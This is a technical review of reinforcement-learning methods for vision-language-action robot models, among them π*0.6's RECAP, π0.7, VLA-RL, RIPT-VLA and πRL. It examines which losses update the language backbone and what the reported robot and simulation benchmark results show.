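Amin and colleagues built π*0.6 on π0.6, which pairs a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 backbone with an 860-million-parameter action expert. π0.6 takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso", generates the next subtask as text ("pick up the coffee cup"), and outputs joint and gripper commands at 50 Hz. π*0.6 adds one line of text to the input, which rates the action that follows.

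To produce the rating, a person first marks each finished episode as a success or a failure. Each time step has a reward of −1, and a failure adds a large penalty at the end. From any moment in a successful episode, the remaining rewards sum to minus the number of remaining steps, so the score favours speed as well as success. To make short and long tasks comparable, Amin and colleagues scale the sums by the task's maximum episode length, which puts them between −1 and 0.

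A critic learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction. Amin and colleagues treat the prediction as classification by splitting the range into 201 bins. The critic assigns each bin a probability, and its loss is lowest when all the probability is on the bin that matches the actual outcome. Its estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities. Because the targets come from recorded episodes, the critic estimates how well the people and earlier policies that produced the recordings would do from a given moment, which may be much worse than the best policy could do.

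The advantage compares two of these estimates, 50 steps (one second) apart. Suppose the critic expects a robot to need another 4,000 steps to fold a shirt, and one second later expects 3,900. The robot spent 50 steps and came 100 steps closer to the end, so its advantage, before scaling, is

$$\hat{A} = -50 + (-3900) - (-4000) = 50.$$

If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the critic now expected 4,200 steps, the advantage would be −250.

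A threshold for each task then turns the advantage into a yes-or-no indicator $I$, which the model receives as the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In task-specific training, Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from autonomous rollouts (the robot's own attempts) counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they raise it until only about 10% does. Policies trained on good demonstrations already succeed often at that task but work slowly, and the stricter threshold picks out the faster stretches. When a person takes over to correct the robot, they always label the corrective actions positive because they assume that experts correct well.

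The label comes after the predicted subtask and before the actions, so it affects only how the model predicts actions. At run time the robot always gets the positive label, and the critic does not need to run.

It may seem odd that a policy can improve by imitating bad actions along with good ones. Suppose a robot grasps a shirt by the collar half the time and by the sleeve the other half, and that 60% of the collar grasps but only 20% of the sleeve grasps earn the positive label. Positive labels then make up 40% of the data, and three quarters of them belong to collar grasps. A model that has learned to predict the action from the label will choose the collar 75% of the time when its input contains "Advantage: positive". The general form follows from Bayes' rule:

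$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o,\ell) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the mixture of people and policies that produced the data. At $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is the policy under the positive label. At $\beta = 2$ the collar's share in the example rises to 90%. Amin and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ by default and sometimes values of 1.5 to 2.5. They obtain these higher values at run time by exaggerating the difference between the expert's labelled and unlabelled predictions, which changes no weights and so cannot affect the backbone.

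### Which losses reach the backbone

The formula needs predictions with and without the label, so training omits the label from a random 30% of examples. For each example, the loss on the actions is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta\big(a^{\text{FAST}} \mid I,o,\ell,\hat{\ell}\,\big)}_{\text{discrete part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha_\tau \big\| f_\theta\big(a^{\tau}, I,o,\ell,\hat{\ell}\,\big) - (a-\omega) \big\|^2}_{\text{flow part}},$$

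where $\hat{\ell}$ is the subtask, $a^{\text{FAST}}$ is the action chunk as tokens, and $\alpha_\tau$ is a weight that may depend on the noise level. The flow part is the same loss as in imitation training, with the label as an additional input. Amin and colleagues justify the sum as a rough bound on the likelihood of the actions. Reward does not multiply either part, and enters only through $I$.

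The gradient of the flow part trains the expert and stops where the expert takes in the backbone's activations. The critic is a separate network, so its loss stays there. No barrier stands in the way of the discrete part. For the policy's backbone weights $\theta_b$ this gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = 0, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = 0, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} \neq 0 \ \text{ in general.}$$

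The last expression matters only if the backbone is trainable in the task-specific stage. Amin and colleagues say that they train the entire VLA end to end and that only the data change between stages, so the token loss almost certainly continues to update the backbone on labelled rollouts. This is an inference from their description of the method, and they report no measurement of how far the backbone's weights or activations moved.

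The threshold and the 30% omission rate determine what share of each kind of data has a positive label, a negative label or no label during training. If 40% of the actions in autonomous rollouts count as positive, the model trains on 28% of them (0.7 × 40%) with a positive label, 42% with a negative label and 30% with no label.

| Data | Seen as positive | Seen as negative | Seen without a label |
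|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in pre-training (about 30% above the threshold) | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Autonomous rollouts, most tasks (about 40%) | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| T-shirts and shorts (about 10%) | 7% | 63% | 30% |
| Human corrections (always positive) | 70% | 0% | 30% |

(The 30% for pre-training comes from the appendix. In the main text, Amin and colleagues describe that threshold as the 30th percentile of the critic's predicted values, which need not give the same share.)

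All of these examples train the backbone. For autonomous rollouts on most tasks, the average gradient of the token loss is

$$\bar{g} = 0.28\,g_{+} + 0.42\,g_{-} + 0.30\,g_{0},$$

where $g_+$, $g_-$ and $g_0$ are the average gradients on examples with a positive label, a negative label and no label. Each of the three makes the recorded tokens more likely in its own context. A high threshold therefore does not shield the backbone from poor attempts. In the T-shirt task, most of what the backbone learns from the rollouts is how to predict actions that fell short of the threshold.

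Plain imitation of the same rollouts would give only $g_0$. The effect of the labels depends on how much $g_+$ and $g_-$ differ from $g_0$. The difference may be small, because the images, instruction and target tokens are identical and the input differs by one short line of text. Much of the change in the backbone during RECAP could therefore come from ordinary imitation of new robot data on a narrow task. Reward also has an indirect effect, because each round's data come from a policy that earlier rewards improved. Separating these effects would require training on the same rollouts without the labels and comparing the two backbones, which Amin and colleagues do not report doing.

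The labels give the backbone something new to represent. The expert gets the word "positive" or "negative" only through the backbone's keys and values. Because the flow gradient is blocked, the token loss is the only action loss that can shape how the backbone encodes these words for the expert.

The model can also train on subtask text, which would give the backbone some language training during task-specific training. The full likelihood includes a term for predicting the subtask, which the advantage label does not affect because the label comes later in the sequence. Amin and colleagues do not say whether the rollouts carry subtask annotations. Even if they do, naming the next step of making espresso uses a small part of the original vision-language model's abilities.

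### Does web data stay in the mixture?

Including web data in training would limit how much the token loss degrades the backbone's earlier abilities. Amin and colleagues report using web data to pre-train the policy, and adding a small amount when training the critic to prevent overfitting. For the task-specific stage, they mention only demonstrations, autonomous rollouts and human corrections.

That omission is inconclusive because the paper's pseudocode also names only robot demonstrations for pre-training, although the text says that pre-training includes web data. The paper also describes fine-tuning the policy on new rollouts "using the same procedure as in pre-training", which could refer to the whole data mixture or just to the loss and the way of assigning labels.

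Whether web data continued to train the backbone while π*0.6 learned from reward is unreported. In 2026, Amin and colleagues published a revised version of the π*0.6 paper at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS). It adds computing requirements and another ablation, but its description of task-specific training again mentions only demonstrations, rollouts and corrections. The π0.6 model card is unlikely to have the answer because its evaluations use the model without task-specific fine-tuning, according to *Pi06 summary*, a set of reading notes on the card.

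If the training mixture includes web data, both of the original protections still operate during reward training; otherwise, only the stop-gradient remains.

### Why each iteration starts from the pre-trained checkpoint

RECAP works in rounds. After pre-training, Amin and colleagues fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the target task with every label set to positive, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning. They use the resulting policy to collect the first rollouts, then fine-tune the critic on all the data for the task, recompute the labels and fine-tune the policy. The new policy can collect more rollouts for another round.

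Each round of fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained checkpoint, not from the previous round's policy, though that policy's rollouts stay in the dataset. Amin and colleagues found restarting this way "useful for avoiding drift over multiple iterations" and add that continuing from the latest model might also work, but they report no comparison.

The π*0.6 paper also does not specify what drifted. It could be the robot's behaviour, the accuracy of the critic's predictions or the model's grasp of language. The sentence that mentions drift also covers the critic, which does not follow instructions, so it probably describes a general instability of repeated fine-tuning. It is not evidence of an observed loss of language ability.

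The restart limits how much change can build up in the backbone. The final policy's backbone carries the changes from one run on the accumulated data, rather than those from the supervised stage and every round of reward training, as it would if each round continued from the last. That run can still be substantial. In the RSS version, Amin and colleagues report that an iteration took about 200 GPU-hours on average on NVIDIA's H100, with a range from 20 to 520.

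The restarts also mean that the policy from the supervised stage and the policies from later rounds all descend directly from the same pre-trained model. Researchers could give each policy the same images and text and measure how far its activations have moved from the pre-trained model's. Nobody has published this comparison, which would show whether the reward stage changed the backbone more than supervised fine-tuning did. A fair test would have to match the amount of data and training, which differ between the runs.

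Pre-training π*0.6 already involves reward labels. Amin and colleagues train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, with advantage labels from a critic that learns from the same data. They call this stage offline RL because the robot collects no new data. The training mixture at this stage certainly includes web data. Returning to the pre-trained checkpoint therefore restores a backbone that reward has already influenced, but that trained under both protections.

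### Specialists, the generalist and what the robots achieved

Amin and colleagues report results for specialists, each fine-tuned for one task. They mention a "final generalist" once, saying they trained it from scratch instead of fine-tuning the pre-trained model, but they give neither its data mixture nor separate results for it. The effect on the backbone could differ a great deal between the two. A generalist trained on all the data together could learn from labelled rollouts alongside hundreds of other instructions and web tasks, while a specialist's final training run may include very few instructions.

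All the experiments used a stationary robot with two arms and three cameras. People judged the outcomes against several quality criteria, which Amin and colleagues combined into a single success label. They report the success rate and also throughput, the number of successes per hour, which rises when the robot works faster as well as when it succeeds more often. The gains in the table are relative to π*0.6 after supervised fine-tuning on the task, unless the last column lists a different baseline.

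| Task | Condition for success | Robot data collected for improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 autonomous episodes in each of two iterations | Throughput up by 50%; success above 90% after the first iteration |
| Diverse laundry | A button-up shirt folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 autonomous episodes and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures fell by about half |
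| Espresso | A double shot served within 200 seconds without a critical mistake | 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections, in one iteration | Throughput more than doubled; failures fell by about half |
| Box assembly | A box folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections in each of two iterations | Throughput fell at first, then improved to about twice the starting level; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
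| Strict T-shirt test | A shirt folded with the collar centred and facing up within 200 seconds | 600 episodes in each of two iterations | 97% success at the end |

The gains appear in long tasks with liquids, cloth and cardboard, and Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight. These results are good evidence that RECAP improves robots at tasks they practise. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reward alone, because the final policies had more data from the target setting than the supervised baseline, including human corrections in at least three of the five tasks. About half of the espresso episodes included corrections, which are always labelled positive and which the model learns to imitate.

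The strict T-shirt test was meant to isolate the effect of reward. Each trial began with the shirt laid out in a way that often made the supervised policy fail, to test whether RECAP could remove that one failure. In the main text, Amin and colleagues say that the policy learned without any intervention data. In the appendix, however, they list about 1,000 autonomous episodes and another 658 with corrections for the same experiment. If those corrections were part of the training data, they may have contributed to the 97% result.

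In an ablation in the RSS version, Amin and colleagues tested the value of the robot's own attempts by training a policy for T-shirts and shorts on demonstrations and corrections only. It did worse than the full method. In the earlier version, however, they say they collected no corrections for this task because the policy had become nearly as fast as the people correcting it, so it is unclear what data the ablated policy had beyond demonstrations. The ablation also removes the robot's attempts altogether, so it cannot separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of more data.

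None of these measurements directly tests language, and Amin and colleagues report no test of instruction following or visual question answering after task-specific training. A policy trained to fold shirts could lose the ability to tell a spoon from a fork and still improve on every metric in the table. The espresso policy might have revealed more, because it can also make lattes and iced Americanos and clean the machine with a towel, and so presumably relies on the instruction. But its quantitative evaluation covers only the double espresso.

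### RECAP compared with AWR and PPO

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and their version of PPO, two other ways of using the critic's advantages, on the T-shirts and shorts task. They trained all three methods on the data from the final RECAP run. Neither alternative improved much on the supervised policy, and both fell far short of RECAP's throughput. AWR succeeded reasonably often but produced slow policies.

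PPO needed a very tight limit on how far the policy could move, a trust region of 0.01, to train stably. Amin and colleagues take the form of this limit from SPO, a variant of PPO that penalises the squared distance between 1 and the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one. With a trust region of $\epsilon$, the objective for one action is

$$r\hat{A} - \frac{|\hat{A}|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2,$$

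which peaks at $r = 1+\epsilon$ for a good action and $r = 1-\epsilon$ for a bad one. At 0.01, the method aims to make good actions only 1% more likely and bad ones 1% less likely than under the reference policy. In online training the reference moves forward with every batch of fresh attempts, so such small steps add up. Here the robot could not collect new data every few updates, and the policy had to learn from a fixed batch. The weak result probably reflects this setting as much as PPO itself, and says little about online PPO in simulation.

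Amin and colleagues argue that sharing the data slightly favoured the alternatives, which learned from rollouts collected by better RECAP policies. However, RECAP started from π*0.6, which had already been trained with advantage labels, while AWR and PPO started from π0.6. Some of RECAP's lead could come from that earlier training.

The comparison also does not show which method changes the backbone least. All three can send gradients into it through the action tokens, and PPO's tight limit applies to the policy's actions, not the backbone's features. Ranking the methods by drift would require comparing the three backbones directly.

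### What π0.7 does with the reward-trained data

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents Physical Intelligence's next main model. It is a new general-purpose model whose backbone starts from Gemma 3, not a continuation of the π*0.6 specialists. Its training data include the episodes that π*0.6 collected during its reward training. π0.7 therefore learns from the specialists' recorded behaviour, but any damage to their backbones could not pass to it through the weights.

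π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and keeps knowledge insulation. Its training mixture contains visual question answering, object localisation, text-only prediction and video captioning, along with demonstrations, failed attempts, human corrections and videos of people. For this model, unlike the π*0.6 specialists, there is no doubt that reward-trained data and web data shaped the backbone together.

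A fuller description of each episode replaces the advantage label. The example prompt contains "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." and no entry for advantage. Speed is the episode's length in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. People score the quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake. Training omits all three entries 15% of the time and otherwise drops each one independently with a probability of 5%, so the model sees the complete set in about 73% of examples. At run time, the prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistake, and a speed among the fastest 15% for the task.

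As in RECAP, π0.7 is trained on both good and bad behaviour, labelled as such, and then prompted for good behaviour. Unlike in RECAP, people rather than a critic provide the ratings for quality and mistakes, and one model covers all tasks. Reward influences π0.7 through the behaviour of the policies that collected some of its data. Ai and colleagues call this a kind of distillation, in which a generalist model acquires the abilities of specialist models. They mention autonomous reinforcement learning on π0.7 itself only as a possible next step.

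Without task-specific training, π0.7 performed about as well as the π*0.6 specialists on espresso, box assembly and laundry, and had higher throughput on boxes and diverse laundry. Ai and colleagues also trained one version without data from autonomous evaluations and another without episode descriptions. Both did worse than the full model on all of these tasks, mainly in throughput. The first version excluded all autonomous episodes, not just the π*0.6 rollouts, so the comparison does not show how much those rollouts contributed.

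A further experiment supports the view that the descriptions make poor data usable. Ai and colleagues sorted laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as worse data was added if the models were trained with the descriptions, but could decline otherwise. The experiment measured only laundry folding, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions also protect the backbone's language ability from poor data.

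Unlike the π*0.6 specialists, π0.7 was tested extensively on following language instructions. In four kitchens and two bedrooms not in its training data, it carried out sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 and π0.6. It also handled unusual requests better, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. The training data always shows trash going into the trash bin and dishes into a separate bin, but when instructed to do the reverse, π0.7 did far better than the earlier models. In a similar test, moving food from the microwave back to the fridge, it succeeded only when a separate 14-billion-parameter image model supplied generated pictures of the next goal.

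These results indicate that a backbone can be trained partly on episodes from reward-trained policies without ruining language following, at least when insulation, web data and many other tasks accompany them. The tests do not show that reward-trained data is harmless in itself. π0.7 also differs from π0.6 in its other data, its memory of past images and its richer instructions, any of which could have hidden a small loss. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7's language following with that of π0.5 and π0.6, but they used dexterous tasks, not the language tests, to evaluate the version trained without autonomous data. Running the language tests on that version would better indicate whether such data harms language following, and including a π*0.6 specialist would show the effect of task-specific reward training.

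As of late October 2026, the posts listed on Physical Intelligence's website include no named model after π0.7. In the latest post, dated October 13, the company announced a trial service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. It did not state there whether that fine-tuning keeps the stop-gradient or mixes in web data, so the uncertainty about π*0.6 extends to models that customers adapt themselves.

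## What do online policy-gradient methods update?

In online reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own training data by attempting tasks, and each update changes the policy that makes the next attempts. The methods in this section do this mainly in simulation, where failures do little harm. Which weights change depends largely on how the model produces actions. If the backbone produces them itself, developers have to train the backbone on reward, and they usually do so through low-rank adapters. If a flow-matching expert produces them, the best-documented method freezes the backbone and trains only the expert.

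### Models whose backbone produces the actions

OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, has no action expert. Two image encoders turn the camera picture into vectors, and the language model, Llama 2, writes each robot command as seven tokens, one for each degree of freedom. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RL*, trained this model with PPO. The log-probability of a command is the sum over its tokens:

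$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \log \pi_\theta(u_i \mid o,\ell,u_{<i}),$$

where $o$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $u_i$ the $i$-th action token. This is the token route in its plainest form.

Lu and colleagues train LoRA adapters and merge them into the original weights before each round of attempts. Their critic is a separate model of the same kind, so its errors do not reach the policy's backbone. Starting from OpenVLA checkpoints already given supervised fine-tuning on each suite of the LIBERO benchmark, they raise average success from 76.5% to 81.0%. Reward training can still ruin a policy when it is restricted to adapters. On one suite, a learning rate ten times higher cut final success from 90.2% to 0.2%, though this result does not establish whether control or language failed first.

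*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) similarly describes tuning OpenVLA through rank-32 LoRA adapters on every linear layer, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to reduce computation. All of the value head's parameters are trained. *πRL*, the main method for flow models, cites the study as a precedent for a critic that shares the policy's network. Because the network is shared, the critic's loss could also update the adapters, unless the code detaches the critic's input (treats it as a constant in the backward pass). *TGRPO* (2025) also tunes OpenVLA through LoRA during reinforcement learning.

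Continuous actions do not by themselves separate the backbone from reward. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, replaces the action tokens with a small head that predicts real numbers from the language model's output. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained it with a method they call RIPT-VLA. A single predicted number has no probability, so they add another head to estimate a spread $\sigma$ and treat the action as a draw from a Laplace distribution around the prediction $\mu$:

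$$\log p(a) = -\frac{|a-\mu|}{\sigma} - \log 2\sigma, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p(a)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(a-\mu)}{\sigma}.$$

The derivative has the same size no matter how far the action is from the prediction. It passes through the head into the language model, where it updates rank-32 adapters.

Tan and colleagues report their largest gains on QueST, a 20-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch on each benchmark suite. Reinforcement learning raised its average LIBERO success from 82.7% to 93.6%, and in one experiment with a single demonstration, from 3.5% to 97.2%. QueST is not built on a large pretrained vision-language model, so these results provide little evidence about how reinforcement learning affects such a model. OpenVLA-OFT is built on one, and its success rose only from 96.7% to 97.5%.

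How these methods choose training data also affects which tasks the backbone is trained on. RIPT-VLA runs a group of attempts from the same starting state, and each attempt's advantage is its result minus the average result of the others. If two of eight attempts succeed, a success has an advantage of $1 - 1/7 = 0.86$ and a failure $0 - 2/7 = -0.29$. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the method discards the group and draws another. An instruction that the policy always carries out therefore stops contributing gradients, although the weights used to carry it out continue to change. Lu and colleagues also sample tasks by success rate. They say this favours tasks with a success rate near 50%, but the formula they print gives the most weight to tasks with the lowest success rates.

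SimpleVLA-RL (Li and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO to OpenVLA-OFT, but accounts of its output differ. Chen and colleagues describe continuous actions with a Gaussian distribution, while *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) and *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), which build on SimpleVLA-RL's version of the model, describe discrete actions. The later descriptions are probably right about the released code, since their experiments depend on it. Under either description, the action comes from the language model's own output. *dVLA-RL* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL scores 99.1% on LIBERO, compared with 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, it reports 68.7% for SimpleVLA-RL and 34.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. It is unclear from these accounts whether SimpleVLA-RL trains all the weights or only adapters.

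| Method | Form of the actions | Backbone weights that reward trains | Penalty for leaving the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-RL, on OpenVLA | Tokens | Low-rank adapters | None in the stated objective |
| *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, on OpenVLA | Tokens | Rank-32 adapters on all linear layers | None in the stated PPO objective |
| RIPT-VLA, on OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous, from a small head | Rank-32 adapters | None in the stated objective |
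| SimpleVLA-RL, on OpenVLA-OFT | Tokens, according to later users | Not established | Not established |

### What holds the policy near its starting point

The last column matters because PPO's clipping doesn't limit how far a policy can change in total, since the reference policy is updated with every batch. With a limit of 20%, an action with a probability of 10% can rise to about 12% in one round and 14.4% in the next. After ten such rounds, each within the limit, it can reach 62%.

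A penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed copy of the starting policy differs from clipping because it grows with the total change in the policy. *Trust Your Instincts* uses such a penalty, with an initial weight of 0.02, to adapt OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 at test time with rewards based on the model's own confidence. Both the penalty and clipping constrain the policy's actions but not the backbone's features.

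In RIPT-VLA's training of OpenVLA-OFT, clipping has very little effect. Tan and colleagues make a single pass over each batch, which they describe as equivalent to plain on-policy training, so the new and old policies are nearly identical when the method computes their ratio. Instead, the learning rate and the length of training keep the adapters close to their starting point.

### Why flow models lack a ready likelihood

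A token model computes the probability of its output as part of generating it, whereas a flow model does not. The probability does exist, and for a chunk $A^1$ that the velocity field $v$ produced from noise $A^0$ it is

$$\log p(A^1) = \log p(A^0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial A^{\tau}}\right) d\tau .$$

The trace measures whether the field spreads nearby chunks apart, which lowers the density, or draws them together, which raises it. For 50 commands with 14 values each, the matrix of derivatives is 700 by 700. A standard shortcut estimates its trace by multiplying the matrix with random vectors. Chen and colleagues reject this approach because the result is inaccurate with few denoising steps, and their models take three to five in most experiments. The deterministic path also leaves the policy little room to explore, since the starting noise is its only source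 of variety.

Both of their solutions rely on Gaussian denoising steps, as described earlier, and differ in how they handle the added noise.

### Flow-Noise and Flow-SDE

Flow-Noise treats the whole sequence of half-finished chunks as the action. With $K$ steps of length $\delta = 1/K$, and writing $A_k$ for the chunk after $k$ steps, the log-probability of the sequence is

$$\log \pi(A_0,\dots,A_K \mid o) = \log p(A_0) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log \mathcal{N}\big(A_{k+1};\, A_k + \delta v_k,\, \sigma_k^2\big).$$

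The robot executes only the last chunk, but a policy gradient can use the probability of the full sequence because the reward depends on the sequence only through that chunk. The first term, the probability of the starting noise, drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the weights. A small network reads the observation and the unfinished chunk and sets each $\sigma_k$. Chen and colleagues train this network along with the policy and discard it afterwards, which makes the finished policy deterministic again.

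Adding noise to every step would normally change the distribution of finished actions. Flow-SDE corrects for this, using a result from the theory of stochastic differential equations. If a fraction $\tau$ of the path is complete, the model's current estimate of the noise left in the blend is $A^{\tau} - \tau v$. Each step removes a little of that old noise to make room for the new:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \Big[v - \frac{g^2}{2(1-\tau)}\,(A^{\tau} - \tau v)\Big]\delta + g\sqrt{\delta}\,\epsilon ,$$

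where $g$ sets the amount of noise and $\epsilon$ is a standard Gaussian draw. (Chen and colleagues print the correction in the form used by Flow-GRPO, an image-generation method in which time runs from the image to the noise. The version here runs from the noise to the action.)

A single number can stand in for the chunk. Halfway along the path, let $A = 0.4$, $v = 0.6$, $g = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.25$. The estimated remaining noise is $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$, and the correction lowers the velocity from 0.6 to 0.575. The next value is therefore a Gaussian draw with mean 0.544 and standard deviation 0.25. Suppose the draw comes out at 0.70 and the action later earns an advantage of 1. The gradient with respect to the velocity is

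$$\hat{A}\,\frac{0.70-0.544}{0.25^2}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial v} = 1 \cdot 2.5 \cdot 0.281 = 0.70 .$$

Training then changes whatever trainable weights produced $v$ so that the velocity rises at this point.

The correction is exact only for infinitely small steps. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on one LIBERO suite, using π0 before any reinforcement learning. With one denoising step, its success rate fell from 63.8% without added noise to 9.4% with it. With four steps it fell from 65.2% to 56.1%, and with eight the drop almost vanished. But more steps make training slower and harder.

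Flow-SDE also uses two nested loops: the inner loop denoises an action chunk, and the outer loop executes it and receives the reward. This makes each episode several times longer for the algorithm. To shorten episodes, Chen and colleagues add noise at only one randomly chosen denoising step per chunk and leave the others deterministic, which doubles the training speed. On the suite where they compared these arrangements, success rates were about the same.

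### Which weights πRL trains

According to an appendix to their paper, Chen and colleagues train all 3.3 billion of the model's parameters during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, they freeze the vision-language model and train only the 300-million-parameter expert, about 9% of the total. They do the same with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. They do this to save GPU memory and because *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* presents evidence that reinforcement learning mainly helps with executing actions.

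The exception is a small ablation on π0 in which Chen and colleagues add rank-32 adapters to the backbone and train them together with the full expert. The ablation uses Flow-SDE and LIBERO's suite of long tasks.

| Run | Backbone | Learning rate | Updates per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Frozen | 0.000005 | 4 |
| First adapter run | Rank-32 adapters | 0.000005 | 4 |
| Second adapter run | Rank-32 adapters | 0.000001 | 2 |

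The second adapter run learned about as well as the baseline. Chen and colleagues conclude that training the backbone has no evident benefit on LIBERO and that joint training needs gentler settings to stay stable. They suspect that LIBERO's scenes vary too little for better visual features to matter.

This ablation is the closest the paper comes to testing the effect of reward on the backbone, but it cannot show whether reward undoes insulation, because π0 was never insulated. It also measures only task success, so the two policies could perform equally well while their backbones retain different language abilities. Chen and colleagues report no run that uses reward to train π0.5's backbone, or all the weights of either model's backbone. The *Z-1* method described earlier does train π0.5's backbone on some tasks.

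For π0.5, the critic takes the backbone's output as input, but its loss updates the backbone only if the backbone is trainable and the code does not detach that input. For π0, the critic is attached after the action expert, where its input includes a partly denoised action, so its predictions are averaged over the denoising steps. In a comparison on π0, a critic attached to the backbone's output predicted returns more accurately than one attached after the expert and led to slightly better policies, even though it did not receive the robot's joint positions. This gives developers a practical reason to attach the critic to the backbone's output.

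When reinforcement learning begins, the expert is already trained, but the critic usually starts from random weights. Chen and colleagues saw success on one benchmark dip before it improved, which they attribute to inaccurate signals from the critic early in training. Lu and colleagues first train their critic alone for several iterations. Without this warm-up, final success on one suite was 80.0% instead of 90.2%. In both cases the harm came through inaccurate advantage estimates. If an untrained critic also shared a trainable backbone, its errors would change the backbone directly. The original argument for a stop-gradient may therefore apply better to the critic than to the expert at this stage, though no published experiment tests this.

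### How much πRL gains with a frozen backbone

Chen and colleagues evaluate the method on four simulated benchmarks. ManiSkill contains 4,352 combinations of objects, receptacles and tables, and MetaWorld has 50 manipulation tasks. Each CALVIN sequence has five consecutive instructions, and the table gives the share of sequences in which the robot completed all five.

| Model and training | LIBERO | ManiSkill | MetaWorld | CALVIN | Average |
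|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, supervised | 57.6% | 38.4% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| π0, Flow-SDE | 96.1% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 78.7% |
| π0, Flow-Noise | 97.6% | 77.8% | 85.8% | 59.9% | 80.3% |
| π0.5, supervised | 77.1% | 40.1% | 43.8% | 61.3% | 55.6% |
| π0.5, Flow-SDE | 97.9% | 90.9% | 70.7% | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| π0.5, Flow-Noise | 98.3% | 89.7% | 66.1% | 84.5% | 84.7% |

The LIBERO baselines are deliberately weak because π0.5 received only 40 demonstrations, one per task. Supervised training alone reaches 96.9% with the full dataset, and reinforcement learning exceeds that by 1.4 percentage points with far fewer demonstrations. The gains on the other benchmarks do not depend on such a small dataset. For ManiSkill, for example, supervised training used 16,384 episodes.

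The backbone did not change during reinforcement learning in any of these gains, including those on a ManiSkill test with varied instructions, where Flow-Noise raised π0.5's success rate from 46.6% to 85.7%. The model's representation of any given instruction and image was therefore the same before and after training. A higher score under new wording can come entirely from the action expert producing better movements.

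Freezing the backbone may also limit how well the policy handles unfamiliar visuals. With Flow-SDE, π0.5's success rate on ManiSkill rose from 40.1% to 90.9% in the training environment, but only from 40.2% to 68.0% with unfamiliar backgrounds and textures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the frozen backbone could not adapt to the new visuals. Their adapter experiment might have tested this explanation, but they ran it on LIBERO, where they did not expect visual adaptation to help.

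Results on new tasks differed from those in new surroundings. In a MetaWorld experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on 45 tasks and tested on the other five. Success on the unseen tasks fluctuated during training but did not improve significantly. They conclude that the benefit lies in "action-level refinement" rather than generalisation across tasks. The design made this outcome likely, because training on reward could update only the part of the model that generates actions.

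They also credit reinforcement learning with avoiding the forgetting that supervised fine-tuning often causes. But they froze the backbone in one stage and trained it in the other, so the difference may come from which weights they trained rather than from the use of reward.

### Where the change sits inside the action expert

Much of what reward teaches a flow model may not depend on language or vision at all. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, compared weights before and after training in π0.5 and several other flow models. They looked in particular at the timestep modules, the parts of the expert that adjust its computation according to how far denoising has progressed. In π0.5 these modules hold about 28% of the expert's parameters. At each layer they take the time $\tau$ and produce vectors that rescale and shift the expert's activations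 $h$:

$$z = (1 + s_\tau)\odot \mathrm{RMS}(h) + b_\tau ,$$

where RMS normalises the size of the activations, and the scale $s_\tau$ and shift $b_\tau$ depend only on $\tau$. A third vector controls how strongly each layer's output counts. Camera images and instructions do not enter the calculation of any of these vectors.

In both imitation and reinforcement learning on one LIBERO suite, 70% to 95% of the timestep modules' weights changed by more than a small threshold, compared with under 5% in the attention and feed-forward layers. Oh and colleagues measured the structure of these changes by counting how many independent directions account for 95% of an update's squared size. In the timestep modules, imitation needed 250 to 650 directions, while reinforcement learning needed only 6 to 30.

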